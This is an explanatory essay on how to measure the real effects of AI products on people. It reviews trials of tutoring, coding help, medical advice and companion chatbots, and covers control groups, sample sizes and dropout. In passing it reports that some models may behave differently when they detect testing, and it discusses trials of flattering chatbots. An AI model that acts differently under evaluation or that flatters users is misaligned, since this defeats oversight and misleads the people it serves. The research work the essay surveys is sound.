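Suppose that version B of the study assistant passes 80% of the learning metrics and version A passes 20%. Before the university can conclude that version B's students will learn more, it needs to know that

- the judge labels the behaviour correctly;
- the assistants treat real students as they treated simulated ones;
- the behaviour helps students learn.

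The checks on judges moderately support the first of these, though less for learning than for behaviours that are easier to recognise. The second is more doubtful. A simulated student keeps talking because its instructions require it to, whereas a real student who gets a hint may paste the problem into another chatbot. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also tested models through the programming interface, without the memory, safeguards and other features of a finished product. Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

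Evaluators have to establish separately for each behaviour whether it benefits people. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, for instance, give fairly good evidence that flattery is harmful. Other research that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite has mixed results. Valdemar Danry and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged logic more accurately when an AI phrased its explanations as questions. Anku Rani and colleagues found in 2026 that conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill in spotting it. A model that corrects falsehoods may therefore deserve its good score for accuracy without making users better at spotting falsehoods themselves.

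A behaviour can also help one user and not another. The learner in the course-choice example may have thought about the decision for weeks and want a frank recommendation. A model that gave one would fail the metric, even though the recommendation might have been what this learner needed.

The researchers do not claim to have linked their results to real outcomes. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call making that link the essential next step, and Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education. MIT Media Lab cites earlier research in which models that had passed conventional safety tests still worsened "user outcomes" in most high-risk scenarios, but those users were simulated too.

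The university could test directly whether the learning metrics predict how well students do without AI. The vendor would write eight sets of instructions for the same model, ranging from full solutions on request to persistent hints, and score each version on the metrics. Before term, the university would publish the scores and its predicted ranking of the eight groups. It would then randomly assign 150 of its 1,200 students to each version and give everyone the same test without AI at the end. Eight versions would make a better test than two, because a predicted ranking of two groups would be right half the time by chance.

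With the students' consent, the same judge would also grade a sample of their real conversations. This would help explain a failed prediction. If a version gave hints to simulated students but full solutions to real ones, the simulation misrepresented real use. If it gave hints to both and the real students still learned no more, the metric rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Even 1,200 students might not be enough. An average over 150 students has a margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations, so if the versions' true effects differed by only 0.1 standard deviations, the study could easily rank them in the wrong order by chance. The university could test fewer versions or recruit other universities. It should also check whether the behavioural score predicts learning better than the model's mathematics score or students' ratings, which are already available.

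A good result would support using these metrics for similar students and assistants, but it would not validate ImpactBench as a whole. Guiding questions may help someone learning statistics but annoy someone who is lonely, so a companion chatbot would need its own study, with loneliness and time spent with other people as outcomes.

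## Testing what people can do with AI and without it afterwards

Simulated conversations leave out how real people use the AI. A patient may describe a symptom badly or ignore good advice, and a programmer may paste in code without reading it. To measure the effects of this use, evaluators have to give real people a task, let some of them use the AI, and later take it away.

### Four conditions

Suppose an accounting firm is considering giving an AI to its trainees, who look for mistakes in clients' accounts. An evaluator plants 20 mistakes in a set of accounts and randomly assigns trainees to check it alone or with the AI. The AI also checks the accounts by itself. Both groups keep working this way for three months, then check a new, equally difficult set of accounts without AI.

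| Condition | Mistakes found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 10 |
| AI alone | 15 |
| People with AI | 14 |
| Three months later, without AI: trainees who had worked alone | 12 |
| Three months later, without AI: trainees who had used the AI | 9 |

Trainees found four more mistakes while using the AI than trainees working alone. But the AI found 15 by itself, slightly more than the trainees found with its help, perhaps because they rejected some correct suggestions. If the firm cared only about this month's accounts, it would do better to have the AI check them alone.

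Neither comparison shows what the trainees themselves can now do. To find out, the evaluator has to measure their unassisted performance, which is how well they do the task without AI after a period of using it. Without AI, the trainees who had used it found 9 mistakes and the others found 12, so three months with the AI left its users 3 behind. If both groups could find 10 at the start, the users lost 1 and missed out on the gain of 2 that the others made.

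The users' drop from 14 to 9 shows only how much they had been relying on the AI. As with the pupils and their AI tutor, evaluators need a comparison group that never had the AI to tell whether using it made people more or less skilled.

### The case for testing people and AI together

Most benchmarks test AI alone. In their 2025 position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They argue that because benchmarks direct research, testing AI without people steers developers towards replacing workers, whereas testing the pair would reward AI that makes people more capable.

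Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* sets out how to score such a test. The evaluator specifies who takes part, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Performance is then

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is minutes of human time. People alone score *f*(0, *L*) and the AI alone scores *f*(*K*, 0). Writing it this way makes clear that the result depends on the time allowed. If the trainees found 14 mistakes in ten minutes with the AI but would have found 17 in twenty, they could improve on the AI's 15, and the firm could weigh those two extra mistakes against the wages.

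However, *f* describes performance at one sitting, so an AI could score well while its users' own skills declined. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose measuring, among other outcomes, learning and whether people trust the AI when they should. They suggest starting with real software problems, which people would solve alone, with AI, or by handing work to it and returning later. Participants would also do a separate set of problems without AI before and after these tasks. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate when working alone made the human-AI team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong.

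*CentaurEval* (2025) compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on coding problems. The people who did best with AI tended to work out an approach with it rather than just have it carry out their instructions.

The main objection to trials with people is that they are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time the results are published. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 in schools in autumn 2023, but the journal version did not appear until 2025. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers can screen models with ordinary benchmarks, refine them with simulated users, and test with real participants only when a system is close to release. They concede that simulated users probably show less fatigue, emotion and bias than real people do.

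This deals with the cost better than with the delay, but trials of learning may stay informative longer than trials of speed. How much an AI helps with a task changes with every new model. Whether people learn from a problem that an AI solved for them depends less on which model solved it, and a stronger model gives them even less reason to try the problem themselves.

### Health advice from a capable chatbot

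A 2026 trial by Bean and colleagues, separate from the review of benchmarks, shows why testing the AI alone can mislead. According to the current version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models, and a control group did not. The models did well on the scenarios by themselves, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care and worse at identifying relevant conditions.

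In the transcripts, people gave the chatbot incomplete information and had difficulty using its suggestions, which suggests that the model's knowledge was lost in the exchange with the user. The participants' symptoms were imaginary, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to. Still, a hospital that saw only the models' own scores would have expected patients to benefit.

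Medically trained people don't always diagnose better with a language model. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, those given a language model did no better than those using conventional resources, although the model did well alone. But *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that, in a trial of 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without.

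The difficulty of the cases may explain part of the difference. None of the unaided students correctly diagnosed one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, so the model had much room to help. Evaluators should therefore choose cases that resemble those users will face, since an AI can greatly improve diagnosis of rare diseases without improving diagnosis of common ones.

### Felt speed and measured speed

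People at work can usually say whether they finished a task, but they may misjudge how much the AI contributed. The evaluation organisation METR tested this with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

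The measured effect was

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1.

Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had shortened them by 20%. It had actually lengthened them by 19%, so a task that would have taken two hours without AI took about two hours and 23 minutes with it, but felt as if it had taken 96 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

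The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. Only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both are probably too low, since between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and other programmers refused to take part. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less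 reason to work without AI.

By then METR thought that AI was probably speeding programmers up more than in early 2025, but it could no longer tell from its trial by how much. This is a growing problem for any evaluation with a "people alone" condition, because people are less willing to work without AI the more they value it. METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks so that participants can't hold back the tasks best suited to AI.

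Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in the 2025 trial. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and the median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. AI tools had improved greatly since that trial, so a large speed-up is plausible, but the threefold figure is still based on respondents' impressions.

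METR's trials randomised which tasks programmers did with AI, so every programmer worked both with it and without it. This is an efficient way to measure speed with few people, but it could not measure learning. Evaluators who want to measure a change in skill have to randomly assign each person to work either with AI or without it.

### What happens when the AI is taken away

Bastani and colleagues randomised nearly 1,000 pupils by group at a large high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. All three groups then took a test without AI.

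| Group | Practice score, compared with textbooks alone | Later test without AI, compared with textbooks alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The practice scores alone would make both versions look excellent. Pupils had used GPT Base as a crutch, and the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented the harm. But as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out, GPT Tutor's users did no better on the test than pupils who had practised alone, even though the tool had more than doubled their practice scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar pattern among students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those with earlier access to AI got higher homework marks but had no detectable advantage in an exam without it.

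In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied professionals learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The AI group finished only slightly sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scored 0.74 standard deviations lower on the quiz. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

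Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How they used the AI | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
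| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The last pattern is encouraging because those two people let the AI write their code and still learned a great deal. But each row covers only two to seven people, so the table is mainly useful for deciding what to test next. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been keener to learn from the start.

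In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 Americans to test whether people also give up sooner after using AI. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where the model had already been given each answer, while the control group worked without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems, which they could skip.

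| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overestimated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, everyone took a test without AI before starting. The control group also had a sidebar, showing answers they had already seen, so that both groups had something removed from their screens. The effect on problems solved fell from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

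A smaller effect is still notable after such a short session, but adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. They had missed some practice, and they may have seen little reason to work hard because their pay didn't depend on their answers and they had just been getting answers from the AI. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

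In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. This gap does not establish that asking for hints protects people's skills, because the people who asked for hints may already have been more capable or determined. Those in the AI group who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the control group, although neither had used AI. Most likely, more capable or determined people chose not to use it. The same problem arises with the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had requested AI later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The paper uses a statistical model to separate this gap from differences in initial ability.

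### Trials that found gains

Other trials found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70% of them did, nearly always choosing ordinary ChatGPT. All the students then took a short test, and about a week later they took a longer test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

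Students with access to AI scored an average of 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders also rated their new essays more highly. The lead on the second test falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the effect on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the smaller gain is more trustworthy in that respect.

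*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial of a more carefully designed tutor, in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort, and they had to solve each problem before moving on. For a random half, an algorithm also chose the difficulty of the next problem, using signs of progress such as how they edited their code and what they asked the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

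The 770 students in the analysis took a written exam with no devices allowed. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (margin of error about 0.02 to 0.28). The advantage was 0.215 for beginners and almost zero for students who already knew some Python. Both groups had the chatbot, so the trial shows that one AI tutor taught better than another, but not whether either taught better than a course without AI. The exam also came at the end of the course, so it doesn't show how much students remembered later.

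Students with the adaptive sequence completed about as many problems as the others but spent longer on them. In this case, more time on the product went with more learning because students used that time to solve problems. An evaluator with only the usage logs could not have distinguished this productive use from the compulsive use that makes engagement a misleading measure of benefit elsewhere.

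Supervision by human tutors may also help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Tutors checked every message the AI drafted and rewrote it where necessary. Pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors alone, a demanding comparison. The trial doesn't show how the AI would have done unsupervised.

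### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, so the results from the Turkish school and the Trio quiz don't show that AI generally harms learning. But an average over such different products and comparisons doesn't help much in choosing a product, so it matters what separates the good results from the bad.

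The most plausible factor is whether the AI takes over the activity that builds the skill. Pupils learn to solve equations by solving them, and GPT Base did the solving for them. The Middlebury students were tested on their topic, carbon capture, which they could still learn about while handing over some of the writing. Those with AI spent a slightly smaller share of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Of the students who used AI, 61% mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, while only 9% had it do the work for them. Students in the 9% group handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

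Participants also had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that assessments would follow and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Under those instructions, it makes sense to have the AI write the code, and many employees and students with deadlines face similar incentives.

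The evidence for these explanations comes mostly from comparing separate trials, which also differ in their subjects, ages and models. A review of university studies, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, casts some doubt on the explanations. It found no significant difference in results by type of task, length of study or model version. Its data may have been too coarse to reveal such differences, but it doesn't support the idea that newer models automatically teach better.

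A single trial could test both explanations. An evaluator would randomly assign people an AI that gives answers or one that gives hints, and independently assign them to be paid for the work they hand in or for their score on a later test without AI. If the answer-giving AI did harm only when people were paid for finished work, a school could keep that AI and grade students differently. If it did harm under both payment schemes, the school would need a different AI.

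### Which lost skills matter

A lower score without AI is a harm only if the person has some use for the skill. Many drivers can no longer find their way across a city without satellite navigation, and most don't regret it. Suppose it saves a driver three minutes on each of 300 journeys a year, or 15 hours. If it fails twice and delays the driver by half an hour each time, the driver is still 14 hours better off. For an ambulance driver, the same two failures could lead to deaths, so ambulance services have good reason to keep training people to use maps. The harm depends on how often people will have to manage without the aid and what happens when they do.

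Programming is a harder case because people use the skill to check the AI. Shen and Tamkin expect memory for the exact form of commands to matter less as AI writes more code, and left it out of their quiz. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to notice the AI's mistakes. A programmer who can't read the code may not discover a mistake until a customer's data has leaked, whereas a driver following wrong directions finds out on reaching a dead end.

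Better AI somewhat weakens this argument. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the person checking its work, a firm may get safer software by having a second model check it instead. But the second model may miss the same mistakes as the first, and somebody still has to decide what the software should do. The firm also needs to know who will be able to take over in ten years. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A firm could therefore improve its senior lawyers' skills while failing to train the junior lawyers who will need to replace them.

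Some skills matter because others depend on them. A calculator can add fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that pupils who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. Persistence may be the most general of these skills, so the rise in skipped problems would be more worrying than the wrong answers if it lasted. A chatbot can take over almost any task that requires thought, unlike satellite navigation, which takes over one skill. People who rely on a chatbot for everything would get little practice in working through difficulties in any subject.

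Otherwise the answer depends on what people want to be able to do by themselves, as with Amira, who wanted to learn statistics, and Ben, who didn't. A test score won't show what they want, so the evaluator has to ask.

Before its trial, the accounting firm should decide what trainees must be able to do without help. It could accept that they forget keyboard shortcuts and the layout of tax forms, but require them to spot an implausible figure. The final test would then ask trainees only to find implausible figures, and they could look up forms without losing marks.

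## Measuring effects that take weeks or years to appear

An accounting firm can test its trainees after three months because it knows which skill to look for. But talking to a chatbot every night, or taking its advice about a marriage, may affect several parts of a person's life, and the effects may take months or years to become clear. Evaluators can follow people for that long or look for an early measurement that predicts later effects. Most trials so far have lasted only days or weeks.

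### Advice from a chatbot, three weeks on

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, studied what happens after people ask a chatbot about a personal problem (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). The 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults, first completed questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other parts of well-being. They chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their own situation. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

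In eight of these, the chatbot gave advice on the chosen topic. The eight versions combined three yes-or-no choices: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific actions, and whether they included the participant's answers. In the ninth, the control condition, people talked to the same chatbot about a hobby. Everyone repeated the questionnaires straight afterwards, and about 95% did so again two to three weeks later.

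At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group, whose chatbot had also made suggestions. Even when an AI grader rated the advice high-stakes, more than 60% of people said they had followed it.

Their well-being did not improve to match. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one score, with units roughly equal to standard deviations. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up they scored only 0.02 lower, with an interval for the difference from −0.07 to +0.04. An evaluator who measured well-being only on the first day would have concluded that advice made people feel worse, and one who counted only how many people followed it would have called it a success.

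People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But in the hobby group, the corresponding difference was 0.17. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to follow advice, so people who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow it and to feel better anyway.

### What the control group decides

Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the result cannot show that AI advice has no benefit. The effect a trial measures depends on its control group.

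| What the control group does | Question the trial answers |
|---|---|
| Has no conversation | Is AI advice better than leaving the problem alone? |
| Talks to the same AI about a hobby | Does discussing the problem add anything to a pleasant chat? |
| Reads the same advice on a web page | Does the conversation add anything to the information? |
| Talks to a friend about the problem | Is the AI a better adviser than a friend? |

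The trial would show no difference between the groups whether both conversations raised well-being by 0.2 for three weeks, had no effect, or lowered it by 0.1. Both groups had returned to roughly their starting levels by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting gain from either conversation less likely. But only a group that had no conversation could show how people's well-being would have changed that July anyway.

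Over weeks or months, people can change for reasons unrelated to AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a semester-long trial that did include a comparison group. Students without the AI programme also became less lonely, probably because they were making friends, but loneliness fell faster among those with the programme.

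A control activity can also benefit people, which can make the treatment look harmful by comparison. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had some people talk to an AI about their emotional lives for a month and others argue with it about UK policy. The first group ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than the second. But compared with people in a separate study who had only one session with the AI, the first group was about the same and the second was better off. The first group may therefore have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

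To compare AI with no AI, researchers usually have to persuade existing users to go without it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for two weeks and a control group of 319 gave it up for one day. The one-day requirement makes the comparison fairer because both groups consist of people willing to stop. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group (*p* = 0.028), but this is modest evidence. Participants knew which group they were in, and loneliness was one of three main outcomes, so a strict correction would require a *p* value below about 0.017. Participants also gave up all uses of AI at once, so the result doesn't show whether giving up a companion chatbot has the same effect as giving up a coding assistant.

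### What repeated conversations do

Two trials looked at how repeated advice from AI affects people's other relationships. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's knowledge of its user matters. For five days, participants talked to a chatbot about relationships. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a summary of a questionnaire the participant had completed, or had neither.

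| Trial | People | Exposure to AI | What the researchers varied | Group without AI | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation | Advice or hobby; style of advice | No | About 95% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or voice; topic | No | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday | Warmth; topic; memory | No | 91% of those who began |
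| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks, 12 conversations | Flattery or challenge | Yes | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five days, 15–20 minutes a day | What the AI knew about the user | No | 90% |

After a month, people who used warmer, more relationship-seeking versions of the AI had nearly the same emotional health as people who used colder ones, with a difference of at most about 0.05 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found that flattery made no difference to general mood over three weeks.

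More specific outcomes did change. Warmer versions left people sadder when each week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral one (an effect size of 0.20), though they spent just as much time with others. Satisfaction was a planned exploratory outcome, and three of the four main outcomes showed no clear effect. The researchers also chose topics in which the user's own conduct was doubtful, such as ending a friendship, where flattery is likely to matter most.

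First impressions were a poor guide to how people felt later. In their first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who compared them after only one session would have overestimated warmth's lasting appeal almost threefold. Over the same month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and warmth made this somewhat more common.

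In the Google DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the chatbot each day whether or not it knew anything about them. Most groups also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. The trial had no comparison group that didn't use AI, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

These trials are good evidence that a few weeks of light use can change how people feel about a chatbot, and perhaps about other people, before any change appears in their general well-being. They cannot show the effects of years of use. Participants in the MIT-OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, a total that someone who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night would pass on the third night.

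### How many people a trial needs

Small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use a product, but detecting them takes large groups. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²,

where *d* is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly reports a difference in one trial out of 20 when there is none. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.

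| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |

Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of people a trial needs to detect it. Giving up Facebook for four weeks changed well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a trial of an AI product would need about 1,940 people per group to detect an effect that small. With 600 students on each version of its study assistant, the university could reliably detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more.

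Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each of three groups to detect an effect of 0.3. They wanted at least 90% power and a correction for testing many outcomes, both of which raise the required number above 175. Their trial could easily miss an effect of 0.1. Luettgau and colleagues did no formal calculation and put only about one person in nine in the hobby group. Comparing its roughly 255 people with the other 2,047 is about as informative as comparing two groups of 450 each.

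Measuring well-being before the trial reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation between people is already present at the start. If starting scores correlate with final scores at *r*, adjusting for them multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 565 people per group instead of 1,570.

Other design choices increase the number of students needed. If the university randomly assigns whole seminar groups to limit the sharing of answers, students in the same group will resemble each other, so each adds less information. With 20 students per seminar and 5% of the variation in marks lying between seminars, the university needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many students as it would if it assigned them individually.

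### People who leave the study

An evaluator also has to recruit enough people to allow for dropout. If 95% stay, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group has to start with about 1,650 per group. In the MIT-OpenAI trial, only 981 of 2,539 people remained after withdrawals and exclusions for missed tasks. At that rate, a trial that needs 1,570 people per group would have to start with about 4,060 per group.

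Recruiting more people to make up for dropouts doesn't help if the AI affects who leaves. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on anyone's life satisfaction. The chatbot and control groups each have 80 people who score 7 and 20 lonely people who score 3, for an average of 6.2. Ten of the lonely chatbot users find it upsetting and leave the study, while nobody leaves the control group. The remaining 90 chatbot users average 6.6, so the chatbot appears to have raised life satisfaction.

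Researchers should compare dropout between groups as carefully as they compare outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues report dropout of 15.7% with AI and 10% without. They found no significant difference between conditions, but the figures they report fit a test that compared only the three AI groups with each other. The AI groups also had 12 sessions to complete, while the no-AI group had only two surveys. The researchers kept all participants in their original groups and used a statistical method to fill in missing data, which works only if the data already collected can account for who dropped out.

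The best remedy is to keep surveying people who stop using the product. Luettgau and colleagues raised the pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for the follow-up, and kept nearly everyone. Keeping participants for a year is much harder. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. The researchers kept the 108 who had given up chatbots in the analysis by counting them as having zero use. They also corrected for dropout, but the correction relies on assumptions about the 63% who didn't answer again. The study was not randomised, so it couldn't have isolated the chatbot's effect even if everyone had answered.

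### Models that change during the study

A year-long trial may outlast the model it tests. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 on GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT that February. Researchers can test a single version throughout and get a clear answer about a model that few people still use. Or they can let the product update as usual, which tests what customers receive but makes it hard to tell which version caused the result. Denton and colleagues add that long-term outcomes are difficult to trace to any single behaviour of a model.

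Kirk and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by studying a behaviour rather than a product. They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary its behaviour on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and relationship-seeking). Users' attachment peaked at about 0.5. They then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28. Evaluators can score a new model this way within a day and roughly predict its effect on attachment. The prediction could still be wrong, because new models differ from Llama 3.1 in many other ways.

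### Heavy users

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users talk to it for hours a day, that this lowers their well-being by 0.5 standard deviations, and that nobody else is affected. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations, and a trial that recruited from all users would need 157,000 people per group to detect it, while a trial that recruited only heavy users would need 63 per group to detect the effect on them.

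Luettgau and colleagues looked for individual harm by counting people whose answers moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety. The share was about 6–8% in every condition. This suggests that a single conversation doesn't have a large effect, but with only about 250 people in the hobby group, the trial could easily have missed an increase from 7% to 10%.

In the MIT-OpenAI trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so people whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more. Adjusting for time spent is also a problem when comparing voice with text, because voice led people to talk for longer. If longer conversations are one way voice affects people,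 the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

A better test would recruit heavy users and offer a random half of them help in cutting down, such as a daily limit they set themselves. The evaluator would compare everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who didn't. Comparing only the people who accepted would bring back the problem of motivation.

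### Withholding AI and assigning it

Trials like these raise ethical problems. Taking AI away for months could harm someone who uses it to read letters or cope with distress, and assigning a flattering chatbot exposes people to something the researchers suspect is bad for them.

Consent and safeguards reduce the risk. Every conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a button for reporting harm, and participants received weekly debriefs and an explanation of the research at the end. In the advice trial, a second model checked each reply and had GPT-4o rewrite any that it judged harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply.

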